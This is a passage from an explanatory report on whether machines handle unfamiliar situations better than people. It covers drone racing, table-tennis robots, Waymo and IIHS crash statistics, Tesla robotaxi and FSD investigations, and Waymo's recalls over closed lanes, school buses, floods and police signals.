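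Both sides relied on a camera mounted on the drone. The pilots stood on the ground and watched the video through goggles, so they couldn't use their sense of balance to detect the drone's movements. Swift had a motion sensor that measured its acceleration and rotation directly. It also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. The pilots' one equipment advantage was a camera that took 120 images a second, while Swift's took 30.

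The race was mostly familiar to both the pilots and Swift. The pilots had practised on the course for a week. Swift had practised on it in a simulation that the researchers had made more accurate using recordings of real flights. Swift's victories therefore show that a machine can beat champions at a skill it has prepared for.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that a human pilot can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, while Swift had no training in recovering from a crash. People also cope with changes in lighting that make the course look different, but Swift's vision system could fail if the course didn't look as it had in training. The researchers suggested training in more varied conditions. That would probably work for lighting, but it would do so by making the new conditions familiar.

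In April 2025, an autonomous drone beat human pilots outside the laboratory, at a championship in Abu Dhabi. The drone, entered by a team from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, first beat the other autonomous entries, then defeated three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest. It reached nearly 96 km/h. The organisers had designed the course and supplied the drones, so the team had less control over the conditions than the researchers in Zurich.

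The Delft drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, with no lidar or radar. With good training and fast control, those sensors were enough, at least for this task. This somewhat supports Karpathy's view of sensors, though a brightly marked course of gates is much easier to interpret than a street.

At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone in the human-versus-machine final.

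### Table tennis against strangers

Table tennis adds a kind of novelty that a racecourse lacks, because each opponent plays differently and tries to make the game difficult. In a study published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people it had never played. The arm moved along rails behind the table. Cameras tracked the ball, and a separate motion-capture system tracked the opponent's bat.

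The robot had learned a set of basic strokes in simulation, using recordings of how real balls travel. During a match, it kept statistics on the opponent and used them to choose among its strokes. It won 13 of the 29 matches, beating all seven beginners and six of the 11 intermediate players but losing to all 11 advanced players. The rules helped it a little, because it could not serve, so the people had to serve every time.

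The robot's opponents were in an unfamiliar situation too. None of them had played it before, and an arm on rails has no shoulders or eyes to reveal its next shot. The better players soon found its weak points. It struggled with heavy backspin, partly because it could not directly measure the ball's spin.

Sony AI's robot Ace, described in *Nature* in April 2026, does measure spin. Nine ordinary cameras around the court locate the ball, and three more units follow it with event sensors, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. These sensors are fast enough to follow the markings on a spinning ball. In matches under official rules, Ace beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals it faced. It later beat some professionals.

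The two robots illustrate the argument about information. Backspin was hard for the first robot because its sensors didn't measure spin, and Ace's sensors do. But Ace also has a faster arm and different training, so comparing the two robots can't show how much the spin measurements helped. Both robots also relied on equipment installed around the table, which a robot in somebody's kitchen would not have.

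People played using their two eyes, the sound of the ball on the bat and the feel of the bat in the hand. The professionals beat Ace in its first matches despite having far fewer views of the ball. They had also spent years learning to read spin from an opponent's movements, though some of that skill was presumably useless against a machine.

### The kinds of unfamiliarity in these tests

The image tests measure how well people and machines handle sensory shift, and machines now do at least as well as people on most of the distortions researchers have tried. However, these tests only require recognizing what is in a single picture, not deciding what to do next. The drone races might also have tested sensory shift if the lighting had changed halfway through, but conditions stayed close to those in training, where machines do best.

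The letter puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 test compositional novelty. ARC-AGI-3 also comes close to testing semantic novelty, because the player has to work out what each thing on the screen is for. In well under a year, the best models have gone from almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 to matching or beating people. Table tennis adds unfamiliar opponents, but the ball, table and aim stay the same.

Unlike the closed motorway lane, none of these tests combines an unfamiliar meaning with a moving body, little time and serious consequences for a wrong guess. None varied the number of sensors on the same machine either, so they don't show whether that would change its lead over people.

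## Do crash records show that driverless cars generalise better?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than people do in the same places. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark, its estimate of how many crashes people would have had over the same distance. Unlike the tests with photographs and video games, this comparison involves moving traffic and real consequences. But a crash rate is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so a low rate isn't in itself evidence that the cars handle unfamiliar situations well.

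### Waymo's figures

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars had 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected from human drivers. They had about 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because they are too rare for a reliable comparison, even over this distance.

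The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
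| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Crashes at junctions often happen because somebody misjudges a gap or misses a red light, and a car with sensors facing every direction should be good at avoiding them. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and a car can do less to avoid these when another driver hits it from behind.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

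Waymo takes data on human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from official estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison.

It also counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that compared its fleet with the crash rate would make its cars look 1.7 times as bad as they are.

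Waymo then adjusts for location, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet drives four fifths of its miles there, the fair benchmark for the fleet is 5.2.

Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. To correct for this, Waymo in effect divides the human count by 0.68, which gives a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its cars. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments,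 so those comparisons probably favour people slightly.

People crash more often late at night, but Waymo still can't match its cars with human drivers by time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied the crash reports that driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Many described scrapes that an ordinary driver would have ignored, so the researchers read each report and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police, disregarding the cost of damaged sensors. To be cautious, they kept the doubtful cases. This left 159 of the 736 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

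Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The researchers compared their crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, and did not correct for unreported crashes.

| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
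| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60% and 75%. Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers did, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt.

Waymo's figures and the IIHS data both show its cars crashing less than human drivers in San Francisco, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. In the IIHS data, the reduction is about 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all reportable crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not give extra weight to the busy streets where Waymo's taxis mostly drive. Their human injury rate was 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's adjusted benchmark.

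In the IIHS study, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo in 13 of the 15 front-to-rear crashes that involved just two vehicles. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and other companies publish little or none. They also criticise NHTSA's records for including duplicate and heavily redacted reports, and for not showing whether a remote worker steered the car or only advised it. They call their method unsustainable because people can't keep reading every report as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

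### What an average can hide

Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. Its examples are a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car and a driver running a red light, which it says happen regularly to a fleet of its size. This is good evidence that the cars handle dangerous situations but weaker evidence that they handle unfamiliar ones, because events that happen regularly also appear regularly in the training data. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. At that rate, something a person meets once in a lifetime has now happened to the fleet about 300 times.

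Weaknesses in rarer situations could easily go unnoticed in the average crash rate. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times in a million miles. Suppose also that people have an injury crash in one of every 10,000 such encounters, and the car in one of every 1,000. These two crash rates are invented, but the totals in the table are Waymo's.

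| Injury crashes per million miles | People | Car |
|---|---|---|
| In the rare situation | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Everywhere else | 3.76 | 0.57 |
| Total | 3.77 | 0.67 |

In this example, the car is ten times as dangerous as a person in the rare situation, yet it still has 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Over 271.3 million miles, it would have had about 27 injury crashes in encounters with police officers at red lights, spread across the crash types in Waymo's figures. The car could do much worse in these encounters and still have fewer injury crashes overall than the human average. If its rate everywhere else stayed at 0.57 injury crashes per million miles, it would match the human average only when about one encounter in 31 ended in an injury crash.

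The calculation doesn't show that Waymo's cars have such a weakness, only that their crash rate can't rule one out.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh agrees that Waymo's cars do better partly because they don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as he knows, don't speed. These advantages make the cars safer even on familiar roads, so they don't show that the cars generalise better. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a better test. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in some of its research, but it has no crash rate for real ones because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

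Professional drivers are a rough substitute. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an older finding that taxi and hire-car drivers crash a third less often than other drivers. If that held in Waymo's cities, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.5, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 73%. Comparing Waymo with newer cars makes even less difference. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. Most of Waymo's advantage would therefore probably remain under a stricter benchmark, though neither comparison concerns unfamiliar situations.

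Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and maps the streets in advance. Adjusting for location makes the comparison with people on those streets fairer, but the cars are still driving on streets already mapped for them. None of the five areas gets much snow. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of people's, which suggests that the cars spent much more time on slow roads.

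Finally, crash statistics include a failure only if there is a crash. A car that stops in front of an ambulance does not appear in them unless something hits it. In July 2026, according to Claims Journal, the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. The closed lanes that led to Waymo's recall in June were on freeways, which the benchmark excludes. The statistics also do not separate cars that avoid a crash alone from those that avoid one with remote assistance, meaning help from a person at a distance.

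### New cities as a test

Waymo's results from a city it has recently entered are the closest thing in these records to an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, and Waymo published its first results from there in June 2026.

By the end of that month the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area and had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 6.44. That is 7 crashes where human drivers would be expected to have about 56, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The serious-injury figures are less informative. In the first 5.4 million miles, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury and human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

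Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Atlanta, the new city, is within that range, so there is no clear drop in performance there compared with the older cities. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. This consistency is good evidence that the cars' ordinary driving skills carry over from one American city to another.

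However, Atlanta wasn't very unfamiliar. It has the same kinds of lanes, signs and traffic lights as the other cities, and Waymo maps a city and tests its cars there before carrying passengers. The cars did less well when something stranger happened. According to Claims Journal, Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after the cars failed to cope with floods, a problem that doesn't show up in the low crash rate.

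Another problem is that the early miles in a new city are the best test of how a car copes with it, but there are too few of them to measure a crash rate. By the time there are enough, the city is no longer new. In the IIHS figure for Austin, for example, the cars had 2 reportable crashes in their first 555,000 miles there, so few that the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026 they had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, but we can't tell from this whether they struggled at first.

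### Many sensors or only cameras?

Tesla's robotaxis seem to be the natural comparison with Waymo's because they use cameras without lidar or radar. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board. Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculates one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles of driving. That is four times the rate Tesla publishes for minor collisions by human drivers, and more than eight times a national rate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

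The larger ratio is probably misleading. One crash every 500,000 miles is close to the national rate for crashes, which Waymo warns against using. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes gives about one every 300,000 miles, which lowers the ratio to about five.

The comparison also depends on how many of the 14 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. All 14 give a rate of 17.5 per million miles, five times the IIHS's human rate of 3.48 for Austin. If only 22% were serious enough to report, as in the older records that Teoh and colleagues read, the rate would be 3.9, close to the human one. The true figure is probably nearer 17.5, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in June 2025, just as Tesla's service started. The safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes. But outsiders can't sort the reports as the IIHS did, because Tesla had heavily redacted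 them, as TechSpot points out.

According to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and had reported about 50 incidents there. Those cars had driven much further than Tesla's and had no safety monitors, so comparing the two companies' incident counts directly would be unfair to Waymo.

Tesla's more recent figures are also inconclusive. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports the company's claim from July 2026, which covers six cities, but Tesla doesn't define "notable". Waymo's cars have driven about 700 times as far. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for Austin, people would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, so a car no safer than a human driver would have a 29% chance of having none.

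Tesla put the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, into service in September 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries were in faster tests with a driver on board.

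In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opens a review of a petition about speeding, NHTSA estimated in October that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The document gives no mileage, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and supporting the claim would require better mileage data than the company has released.

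### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

A separate US investigation, which bears more directly on sensors, concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system in Tesla's private cars. FSD relies on cameras alone and requires a person to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that its view was poor or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

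NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Tesla has said that direct photon counting, its new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the glare problem. But by Tesla's own analysis, an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

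In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far each sensor can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title may imply that radar prevents crashes, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

These crashes fit the argument for complementary sensors, since radar might well have detected the vehicle ahead. But nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish a crash rate, even if gaps in Tesla's data hid others, as NHTSA says they may have. People also crash in fog, and NHTSA has not published a comparison with similar cars that kept their radar. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver, which better software might partly correct.

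### Why the companies can't settle the question of sensors

Waymo and Tesla differ in their maps, software and training data as well as their sensors. For most of the period with usable figures, Tesla had a person in the car who could intervene, and its fleet was new and small. Any of these differences could affect the crash rate, and the published figures can't be used to separate their effects.

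Cruise's record is a reason to be cautious about crediting lidar and radar with Waymo's results, because Cruise's cars had those sensors too. In the IIHS study, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage we can't tell how often such crashes happened. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service soon afterwards.

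Comparing Waymo's current cars with its previous model may be a better test, because the current cars have far fewer cameras and lidars. If Waymo published crash rates for each model in the same city and year, researchers could at least keep the maps and the type of service constant. But Waymo combines all its hardware and software versions in its published results, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group.

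## What do driverless cars do in rare situations?

Waymo has to report safety defects in its cars to NHTSA, and its reports describe individual failures in some detail. A recall of a driverless car usually means new software or a limit on where the car may go, rather than a physical repair. Most of the reported failures involved no collision, so they barely affect crash rates. But the reports are one-sided evidence, because nobody publishes how often cars handled the same situations correctly.

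### Closed freeway lanes

In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo says that its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. But on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed stretch of freeway.

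Waymo then decided on June 8 to issue a recall, which it filed on June 12 and NHTSA acknowledged on June 17. The recall covered all 3,871 of its cars that could use freeways without a driver. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 the whole driverless fleet had the update.

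*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo filed a second lane-closure recall on November 19, along with a separate recall about police hand signals.

Rivers reports that both November recalls cover 4,488 cars, and Hale's (2026) *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* gives the same number for the recall over lane closures. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one press report put the number at 3,871. That was the June recall's total, so the reporter probably reused it. The June recall included only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also include cars with the sixth.

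It is unclear whether the cars' sensors missed anything. Waymo attributed the May failures to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both. It did not list undetected cones as a cause, and a car that steers between two cones has presumably detected them. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. The software might have detected something odd without selecting a response, but a passenger can't tell what a car has detected. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which could mean that they failed to detect the signs or failed to interpret them. Press accounts of the October and November incidents give no technical cause.

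The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. In a statement reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and fixes that followed May 18. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

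On November 17, when the ban became public, Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the incidents near the construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company later said the same of all the incidents behind the November lane-closure recall. But 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be a 9% chance of no collisions in 11 entries.

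### Police directing traffic

In a traffic break, California police slow all the traffic on a freeway by weaving across the lanes with their lights flashing, which gives crews time to clear debris or a crash ahead. On November 10, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake one. According to Rivers, the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

The car tried to steer around the patrol cars, so its sensors had almost certainly detected them, but it seems to have lacked an understanding of why they were weaving. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break because he had never heard of one. He slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer who swerves in front of people with lights flashing doesn't want them to pass. This is a good example of a person handling semantic novelty, though it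 is only one driver's recollection. Hogan is confident that any other driver would do the same, but he gives no figures.

The recall about hand signals came after a collision. Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the cars by November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

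Here the sensors did lose sight of the officer, but another camera or lidar on the same roof might well have been blocked too. A person who has just been told to wait knows that the officer is still behind the passing lorry and that the instruction still applies. A car could keep waiting too if its software kept the instruction in memory until the officer changed it.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

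The car had therefore detected the danger and responded badly. It may not have known how deep the water was, because cameras, lidar and radar mostly register the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath. A depth sensor could have helped, but a cautious driver would treat not knowing the depth as a good reason to stop.

Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. The restriction makes the fleet safer, but it doesn't make a car any better at handling a flood it comes across.

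### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while children could still have been crossing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. Its software has one rule to wait for a school bus and another to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way.

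The cars had detected the buses, so better sensors would not have helped. School buses are also familiar objects. The earlier software already had both rules, and the problem appeared only when a new prediction method made them conflict.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 incidents, a total that Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, cited in an email to Waymo.

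Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, but they continued to pass school buses illegally. The Austin school district reported one incident on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

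### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and the cars waited in the road. They had detected the dark lights and had a suitable rule, but their software's confidence was too low to apply it without help.

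### Did the sensors miss something?

| Situation | Did the sensors miss something? | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closure signs, April 2026 | Unclear | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| Cones, May 2026 | Probably not | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | No public explanation found | No public explanation found |
| Police traffic break | Probably not | No official cause found, but the car seems to have misread the police |
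| Police hand signals | Yes, something hid the officer | The car did not stay stopped |
| Flooded road | No, though the depth may have been unknown | The car slowed instead of stopping |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No | Clearing the way took priority over waiting |
| School buses after the fix | No in one case, otherwise unclear | A remote worker's mistake in one case, the rest under investigation |
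| Dark traffic lights | No | The cars waited too long for confirmation |

In most cases with a known cause, the car received the signals it needed but acted on them wrongly. This supports Karpathy's view that understanding is the harder part of the problem.

Waymo's failures don't show that its extra sensors are useless, because those sensors may already prevent many failures of detection. The remaining failures would then be the ones that sensors can't prevent. The Tesla crashes in glare and dust show that cars with fewer kinds of sensor can also fail at detection.

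### Strange events that went better

Waymo's cars coped only partly with the power cut. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that Saturday. The cars had encountered individual dark lights before, but never a blackout across much of a city. Their usual rule for dark lights still worked in most cases, but their system for requesting help, which had worked on a small scale, did not work at this larger one.

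A collision near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026 is more ambiguous. A child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle. By Waymo's account, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, whose injuries were minor. The company estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Education Week, 2026). Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

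If the model is right, the car did much better than a good driver would have once the child was visible. However, the model is Waymo's own, and it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school at that time of day. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools. The case mainly shows fast detection and braking, which help in both familiar and unfamiliar emergencies.

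### Help from a distance

In remote assistance, when a car's software is uncertain what to do, it usually sends a question to a person who can see the car's camera images. The person answers or suggests a route, and the car still does its own steering and braking. This differs from remote driving, in which a person controls the car directly from a distance.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a case in Austin where a remote worker gave a Waymo the wrong advice. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for a school bus on the morning of January 12 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still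 out.

The car's first response was correct, but a worker's mistake overrode it. If the worker had answered correctly, the car would presumably have waited, and people would have counted this as a success for the machine. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers therefore partly means comparing one person in a car with a machine that has a person on call.

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request remote help. In February 2026, it told US senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each worker helps one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can be receiving help at any moment, although the share could be higher among cars on the road. The only comparable figure comes from Cruise, whose chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time.

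These numbers also help explain the trouble during the power cut. Suppose that one worker serves 40 cars and that each question takes 30 seconds to answer (an invented figure). If every car sends one question an hour, the worker is busy for 20 minutes of that hour. If every car sends one every two minutes because the traffic lights are out at every junction, an hour's questions take 10 hours to answer. Enough workers to handle occasional problems in separate cars can be too few when the same problem confuses the whole fleet.

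Asking for help is a sensible way to deal with unfamiliar situations, and people do it too, but it works much better for a stationary car than for one on a freeway. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres during a 10-second wait for an answer, and may be well inside a construction zone by then. The June recall included more remote assistance to help cars leave construction zones, but this wouldn't keep them from entering.

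### How often people make the same mistakes

People drive into construction zones too. About 900 people died in crashes in US work zones in 2023. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade body, about 60% of highway contractors said a vehicle had crashed into one of their sites in the past year.

These figures can't be compared with Waymo's, because they count crashes while Waymo's count entries into closed lanes. A person who drives past some cones, realises the mistake and leaves without hitting anything doesn't appear in either human figure. A fair comparison would use the error rate

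entries into closed lanes / closures encountered

for people and for driverless cars on the same roads. Waymo's cars have at least 24 known entries in 2026, but the company has not published how many closures they passed correctly. For people, neither number is available. Without them, we can't say whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than people do, although seven doing so in one day suggests a serious weakness.

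People clearly handle floods poorly. The US National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Many of these drivers presumably saw the water and misjudged it, much as the Waymo did. But the figure doesn't measure the share of drivers who reach a flooded road and carry on, so it can't provide an error rate either.

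School buses offer the best chance to compare driverless cars with human drivers, because many buses have cameras that record every car that passes illegally. Based on one-day counts by American bus drivers, there are an estimated 40 million or so illegal passes in a school year. In the Austin case, four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo did, and another passed after it. Waymo's safety board considered human drivers' rates before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the filing doesn't give them. A comparison would also need a count of the drivers who stopped.

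### One fix for thousands of cars

When one Waymo car makes a mistake, engineers can study it, change the software, test the change and send it to every car. The school bus update took 12 days to reach the fleet, and the June construction-zone update took 13. A person who drives into a closed lane may learn from it, but other drivers don't, and no human institution can retrain thousands of drivers that quickly. Fast updates are an advantage in dealing with rare events, provided the first few failures aren't disastrous.

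Updates can spread mistakes in the same way, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Because the cars share software, if one mishandles a lane closure, the next is likely to do the same. Fifteen of the 24 known entries into closed lanes happened on three days. Human drivers are less alike, so one person's error is a weaker predictor of what the next driver will do.

A fix for one kind of closure shows generalisation only if it also helps with closures the engineers didn't have in mind. Waymo's record is discouraging. It improved its cars' response to closures after the April failures, but seven cars drove between cones in May. It then issued the June update, but cars entered closed lanes 11 more times in October and November.

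The number of known entries hardly changed, from 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 to 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet grew over the summer. If its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn period, entries per mile fell by almost three quarters. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the June update helped without knowing the mileage.

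At best, the update made the cars enter closed areas less often, but it did not make them reliable at handling closures in general. Waymo may have thought so too, because it had no finished software fix when it filed the November recall and kept the cars off freeways instead.

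## Do reasoning models drive better in rare situations?

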